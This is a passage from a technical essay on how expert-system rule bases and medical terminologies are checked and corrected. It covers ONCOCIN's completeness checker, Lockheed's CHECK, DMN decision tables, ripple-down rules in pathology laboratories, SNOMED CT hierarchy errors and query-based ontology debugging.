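A full list of combinations can include patients who couldn't exist, such as the pregnant men and alcoholic infants that Suwa and colleagues mention. Some overlaps between rules are intentional. In a system that adds up evidence, an expert may write a general rule and a narrower one with the same conclusion so that the narrower one adds a little weight. The checker cannot distinguish these cases from mistakes, so its designers wanted the expert to judge each warning. If the expert accepted an apparent error, the program should prompt for the reason and use it in later checks. In 1982 the designers were still planning the part that would leave out impossible combinations.

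The checker once proposed a rule for a combination of conditions that made no sense. When the group discussed why, they realized that several yes/no conditions were really different values of one condition. For example, separate yes/no entries for "before radiation", "during radiation" and "after radiation" would give eight combinations, most of them impossible, while a single entry for the stage of treatment would give only three.

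Combinations without a warning may also need review. In C3, Rule 76 adds 50 to the previous dose, even though this is the patient's first cycle of the chemotherapy. Perhaps such patients had already received cytoxan in another combination. An oncologist could quickly answer that, but nothing in the checker's report would lead anyone to ask.

### What the checker found

The group ran the checker regularly while building the knowledge base. According to Suwa and colleagues, it suggested rules that the oncology expert had overlooked. It also found conflicts and redundancies, generally because a rule had the wrong context and so appeared in the wrong table. A misplaced rule can conflict with others in that table and leave a gap in the one where it belongs. Both the oncologists and the knowledge engineers found the tables much easier to interpret than a list of rules.

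The paper doesn't report how many warnings the experts dismissed, or how many mistakes turned up later that the checker had missed.

Later experiments give a rough idea of what such tools can do. In one, summarized by Preece, in *Evaluating Verification and Validation Methods in Knowledge Engineering*, researchers planted faults in two systems for the nuclear power industry. Groups of developers and domain experts then looked for them. Those with a checking tool found almost twice as many faults as those who only read the rules, in 18% less time and with half as many false alarms. Even so, groups using the one real tool in the study found only 59% of the planted faults. (The other tool was a simulation.)

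Preece's *Building the Right System Right* reports another experiment that, unlike that one, compared a checker with test cases. It used a 41-rule system for chip manufacturing and a basic checker that could only compare pairs of rules. The checker found 38% of the faults that researchers had introduced in the specification, 27% of those in the design and 19% of those in the program. Test cases based on what the system was supposed to do found 75%, 92% and 62%. But the system was small enough to test exhaustively, which is rarely true of industrial systems.

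### How the tables grow

With *n* yes/no conditions there are 2ⁿ combinations. Three conditions give 8, ten give 1,024 and twenty give more than a million. If each condition has *m* possible values, the number is *m*ⁿ.

ONCOCIN avoided the worst of this problem because its contexts kept the groups of rules small. Preece and colleagues point out that other knowledge bases don't divide into such small groups. In two of theirs, with about 150 and 500 rules, over 90% of the rules set the same value and would have shared one context.

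Their own checker, COVER, considers only combinations of conditions that the existing rules already connect. It tries small combinations first and skips larger ones that contain a gap it has already found. This saves a lot of work, but Preece concedes in *Validation of Knowledge-Based Systems* that COVER may miss a gap if no rule yet connects the relevant facts.

### Lockheed's CHECK

*Checking a Knowledge-Based System for Consistency and Completeness* (Nguyen, Perkins and colleagues, 1987) describes CHECK, a program that the aerospace company Lockheed built in the mid-1980s to check its own expert-system software. CHECK looks for several flaws that ONCOCIN's checker did not, including circular rules, conditions that can never be met and conclusions that are never used. It also charts which rules depend on which.

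CHECK compares rules in pairs and stores the results in three tables. The first shows how the conditions of each pair compare, and the second shows how their conclusions compare. The third shows whether one rule's conclusion is a condition of the other, which lets the program follow chains of rules and find loops. A set of 500 rules has 124,750 pairs, a manageable number for a computer.

For example, if Rule 2 in the rules for patients with a cough concludes "pnuemonia" instead of "pneumonia", no other rule uses that conclusion, and no rule supplies the "pneumonia" that Rule 3 requires. CHECK is designed to report both problems. ONCOCIN's checker would put the two rules in separate tables and could not connect them.

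CHECK is weaker at finding gaps because it looks for missing values, not missing combinations of values. Suppose one rule covers good blood counts in the first cycle and another covers low counts in later cycles. No rule covers low counts in the first cycle, but CHECK reports nothing because every value appears in some rule. Neither program looks for conflicts that arise only through a chain of rules. Nguyen and colleagues say they analyzed a wide variety of knowledge bases with CHECK, but Preece and colleagues found no examples from real knowledge bases in the papers about CHECK.

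### Decision tables today

People now commonly write business rules directly in tables like ONCOCIN's. Drools, which runs decision tables in the DMN standard, checks them for gaps and overlaps. According to Red Hat's documentation, its decision software runs these checks by default before it compiles a project.

Modern checkers can also handle ranges of numbers, where one wrong character may leave a gap. In an example from the software company Sparx Systems, a row has the range (580..600] when it should have [580..600]. The round bracket excludes 580, so no row matches an applicant with that value. In another table, "below 610" overlaps with "600 to 625".

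Whether an overlap matters depends on the table's *hit policy*, the rule for what happens when several rows match. If the policy is "unique", every overlap is an error. If it ranks the rows by priority, overlaps are allowed, but a row may be *masked*, meaning that another row always outranks it. In one log on Red Hat's issue tracker, Drools lists an overlap between two rows as information but reports the masking of one by the other as an error. ONCOCIN's labels for default rules served a similar purpose, but its checker did not look for defaults that could never apply.

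Too many warnings can make a checker useless to the person who has to judge them. *Semantics and Analysis of DMN Decision Tables* (2016) treats each row of a decision table as a box in a space with one dimension per input, so overlaps are places where boxes intersect and gaps are regions that no box fills. On one large test table, Signavio, a commercial editor, reported 43,552 missing rules. The paper's method reported 518, which would still take an expert a long time to review.

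Calvanese and Montali (2018), in *Semantic DMN*, also address the problem of impossible cases, such as pregnant men. They combine decision tables with a formal description of the subject, so that a checker can take into account which situations are possible. They show that the main checks can run in exponential time, so checking a large model may still be slow. *Context-Aware Verification of DMN* reports that most available tools still check each table with little or no regard for such knowledge or for the rest of the model, and presents a tool that uses both.

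### Complete, consistent and wrong

Suppose an oncologist fills the two gaps in the cytoxan table, deletes Rule 667 and corrects Rule 600. If Rule 80 has 520 where the protocol has 250, a patient in C1 would get more than twice the intended dose, but the checker would still report no problems. It would also miss the rule that classified an old scar as pneumonia. Nor can the checker detect that a relevant fact is missing from all the rules. If poor kidney function should lower the dose but no rule mentions it, the table won't have a column for it. Preece calls this a fundamental limitation of all such programs, which have "no access to semantic knowledge about the real world".

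Suwa and colleagues include a second table, for the drug DTIC, that illustrates the difficulty. The checker reported "No problems were found" for the table's two rules, which reduce the dose when the patient has too few white blood cells. A count from 1,500 up to 2,000 cuts the dose to 25%, and the next range up cuts it to 50%. The default dose is 100%.

When the white cell count is below 1,500, neither rule applies, so the default does. Taken on its own, the table gives a full dose to the patients with the fewest white cells, who are least able to tolerate it. ONCOCIN may well have postponed treatment for these patients before using the table. The default fills the gap either way, so the checker reports nothing, and an oncologist would need to know how the rest of the system treats such patients to judge whether the table is safe.

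## Ripple-down rules: pathologists correcting a system in daily use

Errors that no rule checker can detect often appear only when a system is in use. In 1984 the Garvan Institute of Medical Research in Sydney began using a program called GARVAN-ES1 to interpret blood tests of the thyroid, a gland in the neck whose hormones regulate metabolism. The program produced about 6,000 interpretations a year, and its developers changed the rules as mistakes turned up. Gaines and Compton report in *Induction of Ripple-Down Rules Applied to Modeling Large Databases* that it grew to about 650 rules for 60 diagnoses and became difficult to maintain. The developers could add only about two rules a day.

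*Thyroid Hormone Rules* (1989), a listing of the program's rules, illustrates the problem. One rule, for patients whose dose of replacement hormone may be too high, has 19 tests joined by nested "and"s and "or"s. Some of those tests depend on other rules. For example, more than a dozen rules use the label "hithy" (high levels of the thyroid hormone thyroxine), so anyone who changed its definition had to consider all of them. Rule 11400 appears twice, with identical conditions and wording but different diagnosis codes. At least five rules have the note "possibly wrong see ken" beside them.

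Compton and Jansen concluded from this experience that the trouble lay in how experts respond when asked for a rule. Experts never report how they reached a decision. They argue that it is right, and the argument depends on the situation. A pathologist explaining why a patient's thyroid is failing, and not merely affected by another illness, may say "because the TSH is high". That answers the question well, but it makes a bad rule when a knowledge engineer records it as a general truth. The engineer then has to add conditions to stop the rule firing in cases where it is wrong, and the rules become increasingly tangled.

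### Adding exceptions and leaving old rules alone

Compton and Jansen's alternative, *ripple-down rules*, applies each of these answers only in the situation that prompted it. The expert corrects a wrong conclusion by adding an exception to the rule that gave it, leaving existing rules unchanged. The engine tries the exception only when that rule has fired. *Two decades of Ripple Down Rules research* (2009) describes building and maintaining a knowledge base in this way as the same activity.

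Each rule keeps its *cornerstone case*, the case for which the expert wrote it. A correction takes five steps:

1. The expert rejects the conclusion for a new case and enters the right one.
2. The system finds the rule that gave the wrong conclusion.
3. It shows the new case next to that rule's cornerstone case and lists the differences.
4. The expert chooses one or more differences as the conditions of the exception. If the exception would still capture an old case that had the right conclusion, the expert adds another condition.
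5. The system stores the new case as the cornerstone case of the exception.

Gaines and Compton illustrate this with four patients from a rebuilt version of GARVAN-ES1. All four have low levels of T3, a thyroid hormone, and a low FTI, an estimate of how much active thyroxine is in the blood. TSH is the hormone that stimulates the thyroid. In each rule's name, the number before the point identifies the case and the number after it identifies the diagnosis.

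| | Case 2 | Case 25 | Case 41 | Case 79 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T3 and FTI | Low | Low | Low | Low |
| TSH | Normal | High | High (borderline) | Missing |
| Counted as sick? | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Doctor's note suggests an underactive thyroid? | No | No | No | Yes |
| Correct diagnosis | 32 | 11 | 15 | 14 |
| Rule that gives it | 2.32 | 25.11 | 41.15 | 79.14 |

By default, the system concludes "no thyroid disorder". Rule 2.32 is an exception. If T3 and FTI are both low, it concludes diagnosis 32, the sick euthyroid state, in which another illness has lowered the hormone levels of someone whose thyroid is healthy.

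Case 25 also has low T3 and FTI, so Rule 2.32 alone would give diagnosis 32, but the right answer is 11. Because case 25 has a high TSH, while case 2 has a normal one, the expert adds Rule 25.11 as an exception to Rule 2.32: "if TSH is high, conclude diagnosis 11". This rule would be wrong if it applied to every patient, since the knowledge base gives another diagnosis to some patients with a high TSH who take drugs for an overactive thyroid. Those patients have a high T3, so Rule 2.32 doesn't fire for them and the engine never evaluates Rule 25.11.

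The next error is in case 41, where Rule 25.11 fires and gives diagnosis 11 instead of 15. The system compares the new patient with case 25. The new patient counts as sick, is not in the age group for ovulation, and has a TSH that is only just too high. The expert chooses sickness as the condition for Rule 41.15, which becomes an exception to the exception: "if the patient is sick, conclude diagnosis 15".

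In case 79 the TSH result is missing, so Rule 25.11 can't fire. The system keeps diagnosis 32 from Rule 2.32, but the correct diagnosis is 14. The expert now compares the case with case 2 and picks two differences as conditions for a new rule, the missing TSH and the note about an underactive thyroid. The expert also adds a third condition, that the patient is sick. The patient in case 2 was sick too, so this condition doesn't help separate the two cases and only makes the rule narrower. The new rule, Rule 79.14, becomes a second exception to Rule 2.32, and the engine tries it if Rule 25.11 fails.

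None of these corrections changed the diagnosis of an earlier case in the table. Each new rule could affect only patients who had received their diagnosis from one particular rule, so the expert didn't need to know the rest of the knowledge base. Two rules can't conflict, because every patient gets exactly one diagnosis. Gaines and Compton report that the rebuilt system had about 550 rules, which were simpler than the old ones, and that the rate of adding rules rose from two a day to ten an hour.

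### What the comparison cannot decide

In case 41, the expert could have chosen the borderline TSH instead of sickness. Either condition excludes case 25, so the system would accept either, but they lead to different diagnoses for later patients. In the 1989 listing, a patient counts as sick if the doctor's note mentions, say, a fever or diabetes, or if the patient is over 70. If the rebuilt system kept that definition, Rule 41.15 gives diagnosis 15 to everyone over 70 with low T3, low FTI and a high TSH, however high. If the borderline TSH was the real medical reason, some of those patients get the wrong diagnosis until a pathologist notices and adds another exception.

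The check on old cases also covers only the cases that the system has stored. Compton, Preston and colleagues, in *Knowledge based systems that have some idea of their limits*, say that this is not total validation and protects past performance only on these cornerstone cases. TEIRESIAS checked even less, since it reran only the case that had gone wrong. But the check preserves whatever the expert decided about a stored case, including a mistake. If medical opinion about case 25 changes, someone has to revise the stored diagnosis, or the check will keep enforcing the old one.

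Sometimes a new patient has the same recorded data as an old one but needs a different diagnosis, so no exception can separate them. Gaines and Compton suggest that the expert can look for missing data, list both diagnoses, or add an attribute that the system did not record before.

The rules are also harder to understand on their own. "If the patient is sick, conclude diagnosis 15" makes no sense to a doctor who can't see the two rules above it. A trace therefore has to include the rules that fired but were then overridden by an exception. Logtalk's *ripple down rules*, an open-source version of the method, records whether each rule fired and whether its conclusion counted.

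### Several conclusions for one patient

A patient may have diabetes, high cholesterol and a thyroid problem, and the laboratory report should cover all three. In *Simulated Expert Evaluation of Multiple Classification Ripple Down Rules*, Kang, Preston and Compton describe a version of the method for such cases. The engine tries every rule at the top level, then the exceptions to each rule that fired, then the exceptions to those. The report includes the conclusion of the last rule that fired in each chain.

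Suppose the report has a correct comment on diabetes, a wrong one on cholesterol, and no comment on the thyroid. The pathologist can add a new top-level rule for the thyroid comment. She can replace the cholesterol comment by adding an exception with a better comment, or remove it by adding a *stopping rule*, which is an exception with no conclusion. Stopping rules matter because conflict is possible again. Two chains may produce contradictory comments, and a pathologist has to notice this and remove one of them.

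A new top-level rule could apply to any stored case, so the pathologist may need to compare the new case with more than one of them. The system shows the new case next to one stored case, and the pathologist picks a difference between them as a condition of the rule. The system then drops every stored case that this condition excludes and shows one of those that remain. For example, a new patient may differ from one stored patient only in having diabetes and from another only in taking a certain drug. No single condition excludes both, so the rule needs two. The rule doesn't need to exclude stored cases that already have the new conclusion. According to Compton and colleagues, experts usually reached a precise enough rule after seeing two or three stored cases.

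Kang and colleagues tested the method with simulated experts, programs that chose conditions using rules learned from data on thyroid tests, chess and tic-tac-toe. The resulting knowledge bases had error rates close to those of rules that a machine-learning program produced directly, except when the simulated expert chose conditions at random. Comparing cases is therefore not enough to produce good rules, because someone has to know which differences matter. The experiment involved no people, so it didn't measure how well pathologists choose conditions.

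### From one hospital to a company

The first large system of this kind was PEIRS, which added comments to laboratory reports at St Vincent's Hospital in Sydney from 1991 to 1995. It used the single-conclusion version. According to *Industrial Applications of Ripple-Down Rules*, the laboratory issued about 500 reports a day, PEIRS commented on about 100 of them, and a pathologist checked the comments. The system began daily use with about 200 rules and ended with about 2,000. A chemical pathology registrar (a doctor in specialist training) built all of them. Kang and colleagues say a programmer was needed only at the start, to set up the data.

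PEIRS ended because the hospital installed a new information system that could not send cases to it or receive its comments, not because its rules had failed. Members of the group then helped found Pacific Knowledge Systems, which sells the multiple-conclusion version to laboratories as RippleDown.

*Experience with Ripple-Down Rules* (Compton, Peters and colleagues, 2006) analyzed 29 months of logs from a laboratory company that used this software. Its pathologists added more than 16,000 rules while the system processed about six million cases, or roughly one rule for every 375 cases. Each rule took an average of 77 seconds to add, for a total of about 340 hours. Pathologists edited fewer than 1.5% of the reports.

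The 77 seconds cover only the time spent on the rule itself. *Industrial Applications of Ripple-Down Rules* explains that the pathologist has already spotted the important feature of the case by then and only has to select it. The logged time excludes the work that needs medical training, which is reading the report, noticing the error and deciding what the report should say.

*Experience with long-term knowledge acquisition* (2011) followed the company's users for longer. Experts were still adding rules years after a system went into use, and the size and age of the knowledge base did not slow them down. One knowledge base of 3,000 rules took about 28 hours of rule-building in its first year and ten hours or less in each later year. This is good evidence that the method solved the problem with GARVAN-ES1, in which every new rule made the next one harder to add.

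The 2011 study assumes that experts kept adding rules because the knowledge needed changing and the software made changing it easy. The thyroid data give some support to the idea that the knowledge needed changing. Gaines and Compton divided 43,472 cases from about ten years into eight successive groups and had a learning program build rules from the first group. The rules were wrong for 0.5% of the cases in that group, 4.3% in the next and 14.1% in the fifth. Part of the increase came from new hospital procedures in 1984. Errors would probably have risen in a similar way at a laboratory that stopped correcting its rules.

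### How reports go out unchecked

Laboratories issue too many reports for a pathologist to read each one. Pacific Knowledge Systems' *RippleDown Knowledge Builder Ver 8.1* (2020), a product manual, states that the expert reviews the first report of each kind before it goes to a doctor. The expert then chooses whether the system may automatically release all, some or none of the later reports of that kind.

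*Auto-Validation with RippleDown®* (Compton, 2013) describes how a pathologist decides how many reports can go out unchecked. The system counts how often staff have sent out a particular report without changing it. When the pathologist trusts the report enough, she sets the percentage that may go out unchecked, and the system picks the rest at random for someone to read. She can change the percentage later and set different percentages for different parts of a report. In one knowledge base, the unchecked share rose to about 14% after 2,000 cases, 40% after 4,000 and 80% after 8,000.

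Checking a random sample is a slow way to find rare errors. Suppose a laboratory issues a certain report 200 times a month and checks 5% of them, or ten reports. If one report in a hundred is wrong, the first wrong one would take ten months on average to appear in the sample, and about 190 unchecked reports would go out each month in the meantime.

Experts can instead check the unusual cases. Compton and colleagues had a system record the range of values it had seen for each chain of rules and warn the expert whenever a new case fell outside that range. When they rebuilt 600 rules of a medical system by hand, the warnings caught every error, although about 40% of cases triggered an unnecessary warning. In larger tests with simulated experts, the warnings caught many errors but not all. They can miss an unusual combination of values when each value is normal by itself.

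From April to September 2011, twelve laboratories with 185 knowledge bases processed about 7.5 million reports and released 85.4% of them without checking them. Staff changed 9.7% of the reports they checked, or about 1.5% of all reports. Compton concludes that the system gave appropriate advice in 98.5% of cases.

That figure overstates the system's accuracy because it counts every unchecked report as correct. Reviewers changed nearly one in ten of the reports they read. The true error rate is probably much lower, since the laboratories kept the less reliable kinds of report for checking. Many of the changes also did not correct errors: trainees reworded comments to suit themselves, and staff deleted notes that were meant only for them. The error rate in the random samples of trusted reports would be the most useful figure, but Compton does not give it separately.

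Across the twelve laboratories, experts added rules for only 3.5% of the reports that staff had changed. One laboratory, which reported on bone density and checked every report, added rules for 53%. Compton considers the rate of new rules the better measure of real errors, because each new rule means a senior pathologist has judged that the advice should be different in future. But this rate would also be low if staff fixed the same error by hand each time and never told the person who writes the rules.

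A low edit rate is similarly ambiguous. In one knowledge base the rate fell to zero even though nobody had added more rules. Compton thinks the staff had decided that their small changes weren't worth making. They may also have started approving reports without reading them closely, which would look the same in the logs.

According to the manual, the software is decision support, and the laboratory's own experts create and maintain the rules. If a wrong comment harms a patient, this suggests that responsibility lies with the pathologist who wrote the rule and with whoever decided that such reports no longer had to be read before release. A laboratory would need a record of both decisions to find out what went wrong.

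### What counted as correct

The evidence covers millions of real reports, far more than the evidence for TEIRESIAS or ONCOCIN's checker. Most of it comes from people with a stake in the product. The 2006 log study was written by people who held shares in the vendor or worked for it, and *Industrial Applications of Ripple-Down Rules* notes that Compton has a small shareholding. This is a reason to be cautious about their conclusions, but less so about simple counts of rules and seconds.

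The larger problem is that a report counted as "correct" when the pathologist was satisfied with it. The logs contain no second opinion and no information about what happened to the patients. *Industrial Applications of Ripple-Down Rules* cites a 2016 study in which comments recommending a specialist increased the detection of an inherited form of high cholesterol. That suggests good comments help patients, but it doesn't show that the other comments in these knowledge bases were right.

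Pathologists can also differ widely in how detailed they want the advice to be. Two laboratories in the same field built 1,036 and 9,307 rules. Some of the difference may come from their patients, since a laboratory that sees more unusual cases will need more exceptions. But a ninefold gap is hard to reconcile with the idea that experts in a field share one set of rules that a knowledge engineer only has to extract. One pathologist may accept a general comment where another wants separate advice for each age group and drug. Neither is necessarily wrong, and the number of rules doesn't show which laboratory gives better advice.

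Compton's figures on checking support the same conclusion. The share of thyroid reports that laboratories released unchecked ranged from 73.1% to 98.0%. Workload alone can't explain this variation, because the two laboratories with the fewest reports were at opposite ends of the range. In two studies of Valab, an older program that approves laboratory results, experts who looked at the same reports would have released between 75% and 95% of them.

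Ripple-down rules let each laboratory apply its own judgment consistently, but they don't help two pathologists settle a disagreement. If both work on one knowledge base, the later one can add an exception that overrides the earlier one's rule for almost every patient except the cornerstone case, without the two having to resolve which of them is right.

### Letting a program suggest the rule

Adding exceptions one at a time also produces more rules than necessary. Gaines and Compton's learning program, Induct, built 195 rules from 8,000 thyroid cases, while experts had written about 550 by hand. On the remaining 1,514 cases, Induct's rules had an error rate of 2.3%, compared with 2.8% for the experts' rules. The program had an advantage because it could analyze all the cases at once, while an expert responds to one error at a time. A large rule set can also make more work for the expert,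 who has to correct the same mistake under every rule where it occurs because each exception affects only one rule.

Gaines and Compton still saw a need for experts. A new system may have too few cases to learn from, and a program can only use the attributes already in the data, whereas a pathologist can add one that nobody had thought to record. They proposed having Induct suggest a rule, which takes less than a second, and having the expert accept or change it.

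A language model could make such suggestions from medical knowledge as well as from stored cases. In case 41, it might have pointed out that the borderline TSH was a better reason than sickness. Nobody seems to have published a system that combines language models with ripple-down rules. The closest work is *RuleChef* (2026), which turns a language model's knowledge of a task into rules that people can edit.

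## Medical terminologies: finding which statements cause a contradiction

A ripple-down exception affects only the patients who would otherwise have received one particular conclusion. Statements in a medical terminology, a shared dictionary of diseases, drugs and body parts, can have much wider effects. If a terminology puts an artery in the wrong part of the body, it also puts every disease of that artery there.

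SNOMED CT is the most comprehensive clinical terminology. More than 80 countries use it, and its international edition has over 378,000 concepts and 1.33 million relationships, according to *A harmonized SNOMED Clinical Terms components quality assurance framework* (Lee, Minshall and Lau, 2026). Hospitals record diagnoses in SNOMED CT codes, and researchers and decision-support programs rely on those codes to find patients.

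### How one statement spreads

SNOMED CT is an *ontology*, a formal description of the things in a subject and how they relate. It is written in a *description logic*, a language that restricts what a statement can express so that a program can reliably work out what follows. Typical statements are "every viral pneumonia is a pneumonia" and "every pneumonia is in the lung". A *reasoner*, the inference engine for such a language, combines these statements to work out where each concept belongs in the hierarchy.

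People don't write most of those placements down, so they may not notice when one is missing. In an example from *Analysing Syntactic Regularities and Irregularities in SNOMED-CT*, the reasoner classifies "Dizziness present" and "Paralysis present" as kinds of "Clinical finding present". It doesn't classify "On examination - joint effusion present" that way, because the concept's definition doesn't imply that placement.

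Such gaps affect searches of patient records. A search for a disease returns every patient coded with that disease or anything below it in the hierarchy. SNOMED CT once lacked the link from "phlebitis of the anterior tibial vein" to "phlebitis of tibial vein", so a search for the broader condition would have missed patients with the narrower one.

Hao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Quantitatively assessing the impact of the quality of SNOMED CT subtype hierarchy*, measured this effect in the records of about seven million American patients, using 407 missing links and 48 wrong ones that experts had confirmed. The missing links significantly reduced the share of relevant patients that searches found, and the wrong links significantly increased the share of irrelevant ones. The study's definitions guaranteed the direction of these results, because a missing link can only lose patients and a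 wrong link can only add them. The measure is more useful for ranking errors, so that maintainers can first fix those that affect the most patients.

### The foot in the pelvis

In *Getting the foot out of the pelvis*, Rector, Brandt and Schneider (2011) checked whether SNOMED CT's hierarchies were good enough for two practical projects. They found that SNOMED CT classified diabetes as a disease of the abdomen, failed to classify a heart attack as ischemic heart disease (disease from poor blood supply to the heart), and placed the arteries of the foot in the abdomen.

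A few reasonable statements can together produce an error. For example, one author might state that the arteries of the foot ultimately branch from the iliac artery, another that a branch is part of the artery it comes from, and a third that the iliac artery and all its parts are in the pelvis. The reasoner would then conclude that the arteries of the foot are in the pelvis. Rector and colleagues list the treatment of branches among the areas that need systematic rewriting, because patching individual errors would leave the cause in place.

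They looked for errors in the hierarchy the reasoner produced, starting with concepts that matter in clinical work. They advise checking a concept's ancestors before its descendants, because there are fewer ancestors. When an ancestor made no medical sense, they traced it to its root cause, changed that, and ran the reasoner again to confirm that the change had only the intended effects. In many cases they could not have found or corrected the cause without the reasoner. They also recommend running regression tests for every known problem before each release.

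The work took less than three person-months, and the researchers estimated that a small team could thoroughly check the most important diagnoses in under two years. They call the study preliminary and add that there was no definitive consensus on every point.

Like a wrong dose in ONCOCIN's tables, these errors did not necessarily cause a contradiction, so someone who knew medicine had to notice them. SNOMED International, which maintains the terminology, also runs more than 200 scripts before a release, but Lee and colleagues explain that these mainly test whether the content follows technical rules.

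Repairs can take years. Hao and colleagues collected 812 missing links that experts had confirmed in editions from 2015 to 2022, and found that the September 2023 edition had fixed 368 of them. Anatomy was still being revised eleven years after Rector's study, when SNOMED International's *SNOMED CT July 2022 International Edition* (2022) described a plan to remodel about 35,000 anatomical concepts with explicit "part of" relationships.

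When the terminology's maintainers retire a concept or a name, they usually record a reason, such as "duplicate" or "ambiguous". According to Lee and colleagues, they record no reason when they retire a relationship. A hospital whose search starts returning different patients may therefore find the relationship that changed but not why it changed. TEIRESIAS, by contrast, stored at least a short reason with each new rule.

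### Justifications and diagnoses

Debugging programs can do part of this tracing automatically once someone has identified an unwanted conclusion or the reasoner has found a contradiction. The following four statements contain one:

1. Aspirin is an antiplatelet drug.
2. Antiplatelet drugs are anticoagulants.
3. Anticoagulants need INR monitoring.
4. Aspirin does not need INR monitoring.

The INR test measures how long blood takes to clot. Doctors use it to adjust the dose of the anticoagulant warfarin. Antiplatelet drugs stop blood cells called platelets from clumping, while anticoagulants interfere with clotting proteins. People often call both "blood thinners", so statement 2 is an easy mistake.

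Statements 1, 2 and 3 imply that aspirin needs INR monitoring, which contradicts statement 4. A program that only compared statements in pairs would miss this, because no two of them conflict. The four statements form a *justification*, a minimal set of statements that produces the unwanted result, so removing any one of them removes the contradiction.

To find a justification, a program can remove one statement at a time and use the reasoner to check whether the contradiction remains. If the contradiction disappears, the program puts the statement back. The statements left at the end form a justification. *Interactive ontology debugging* (Shchekotykhin, Friedrich and colleagues, 2011) uses a faster method, QuickXplain, which removes whole blocks of statements at once. For a justification of *k* statements in an ontology of *s*, it needs at most 2*k*(log₂(*s*/*k*) + 1) checks. Finding a justification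 of four statements among 33,000 would take at most about 112 checks.

A *diagnosis* is a set of statements whose removal breaks every justification, with no statement removed unnecessarily. It therefore contains at least one statement from each justification, and mathematicians call such a set a *minimal hitting set*. The computer scientist Raymond Reiter used these sets in a general theory of diagnosis in 1987, and most ontology debuggers build on his approach. The four statements about aspirin form a single justification, so there are four possible diagnoses, each with one statement.

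One "smallest" diagnosis can contain more statements than another. Suppose another author has added statement 5, "Aspirin is an anticoagulant". Statements 3, 4 and 5 then form a second justification. Removing either statement 3 or statement 4 breaks both justifications, so each is a diagnosis on its own. The other two diagnoses are statements 1 and 5, and statements 2 and 5. Only removing statements 2 and 5 eliminates both false claims about what kind of drug aspirin is, but a tool that preferred fewer deletions would rank it behind removing statement 3 or 4. If an expert deleted only statement 2, the contradiction would remain, much as the doctor's correction to the pneumonia rule had no effect because of a redundant rule.

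A few justifications can produce many diagnoses. In a transport ontology with 1,300 statements, Shchekotykhin and colleagues found only nine justifications but 1,782 diagnoses, too many for an expert to choose from sensibly. In very large collections of facts, even finding all the justifications can take too long, according to *Dealing with Inconsistency for Reasoning over Knowledge Graphs* (2025), a survey of the field.

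### Two questions about aspirin

A debugger can narrow the list by asking an expert about the subject. Without statement 5, there are four candidates for the faulty statement, and each leads to different answers:

| Faulty statement | Is aspirin an antiplatelet drug? | Is aspirin an anticoagulant? | Does aspirin need INR monitoring? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Aspirin is an antiplatelet drug | No | No | No |
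| 2. Antiplatelet drugs are anticoagulants | Yes | No | No |
| 3. Anticoagulants need INR monitoring | Yes | Yes | No |
| 4. Aspirin does not need INR monitoring | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The answers in each row follow from the three statements that remain. If statement 2 is wrong, for example, aspirin is still an antiplatelet drug, and it can't be an anticoagulant because it doesn't need INR monitoring.

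The debugger's first question is "Is aspirin an anticoagulant?" The expert answers no, which rules out statements 3 and 4 as the fault. The second question is "Is aspirin an antiplatelet drug?" The expert answers yes, which rules out statement 1 and leaves statement 2 as the only candidate.

The expert still has to decide what should replace statement 2. Suppose the ontology also states that anticoagulants increase the risk of bleeding. Using statement 2, the reasoner correctly concluded that aspirin does too, although for the wrong reason. Deleting statement 2 removes that conclusion. The expert can restore it by adding "antiplatelet drugs increase the risk of bleeding", but the debugger won't suggest this. It can only protect conclusions that someone has listed as required.

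### A false statement that nothing contradicts

Statement 3 is also false, because newer anticoagulants such as apixaban don't need routine INR monitoring. The debugger ruled out statement 3 as the cause of the contradiction about aspirin, but did not check whether it was true of other drugs. Removing statement 2 makes the ontology consistent, so the session ends.

If someone later adds apixaban as an anticoagulant, the reasoner will infer that patients on apixaban need INR tests. This causes no contradiction unless someone also states that these patients don't need them. The debugger treated statement 3 as a possible error only while it was part of a justification, and even then its questions were only about aspirin. The formal definition that Shchekotykhin and colleagues use treats every statement outside the chosen diagnosis as correct.

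A pharmacist reading statement 3 might well spot the problem, as might a clinician using Rector's method to look upward from "apixaban" in the finished hierarchy. The debugger complements this kind of reading because it finds causes that are hard to see, but only after someone points out the symptom.

### Choosing the next question

The question about anticoagulants was a good place to start because either answer would have eliminated two of the four candidates. The *split-in-half* strategy is to always choose the question that comes closest to halving the candidates. With *n* candidates and perfect splits, it takes log₂ *n* questions, which is two for four candidates and about eleven for 1,782. In practice, the available questions rarely split the candidates evenly. Some candidates may also predict neither answer, and these remain whatever the expert says.

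Another strategy takes into account that some faults are more likely than others. If the candidates that predict "yes" have a total probability of *p*, and every candidate predicts an answer, the expected information from a question is

−*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*) bits.

This is highest, at 1 bit, when "yes" and "no" are equally likely. If the four statements about aspirin are equally likely to be wrong, it is 1 bit for the anticoagulant question and 0.81 bits for each of the others.

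Now suppose that authors often make mistakes with "not", so the debugger gives statement 4 a probability of 0.7 of being wrong and each of the others 0.1. The question about INR monitoring is now expected to provide 0.88 bits of information and the anticoagulant question only 0.72, so the monitoring question comes first. The session takes only one question if statement 4 is wrong, but three instead of two if statement 2 is wrong.

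Shchekotykhin and colleagues estimate the probability that a statement is wrong from how it is written. A user may say, for example, that "not" is used wrongly 1% of the time and "some" 5%. A statement with more of these words gets a higher probability of error. After each answer, the debugger updates the probabilities with Bayes' rule, and it stops when one diagnosis is sufficiently more probable than the next.

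The comparison covered seven real ontologies and used simulated answers. When the estimates were good or average, the information-based strategy usually needed fewer questions, saving up to 60%. In an economics ontology with 864 diagnoses, one set of good estimates reduced the average from 7.9 questions to 3.2. With bad estimates, the strategy could do worse than splitting in half. In one such test on a university ontology, it needed an average of 10.0 questions, compared with 7.0 for splitting in half. In a medical ontology with over 33,000 statements, it found planted faults with an average of three to five questions and about three minutes of computing.

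### When people answer

The simulated experts never made a mistake, and a debugger is guaranteed to find the right diagnosis only if the answers it gets are correct. Real users have to understand both the questions and the statements behind them.

In a 2011 study, *The cognitive complexity of OWL justifications*, Horridge and colleagues tested how well 14 undergraduates understood justifications. *Are Query-Based Ontology Debuggers Really Helping Knowledge Engineers?* (Rodler, Jannach and colleagues, 2019) reports that some justifications were easy to understand and others hard, but that the group was too small to show why. Readers can therefore fail to see what is wrong even when a justification contains exactly the right statements.

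Rodler and colleagues ran two larger studies with computer science students who had some training in ontologies. The researchers planted faults in one ontology about a university and another about an IT center. Each student got a written description of the ontology's intended content and used OntoDebug, a debugger for the ontology editor Protégé.

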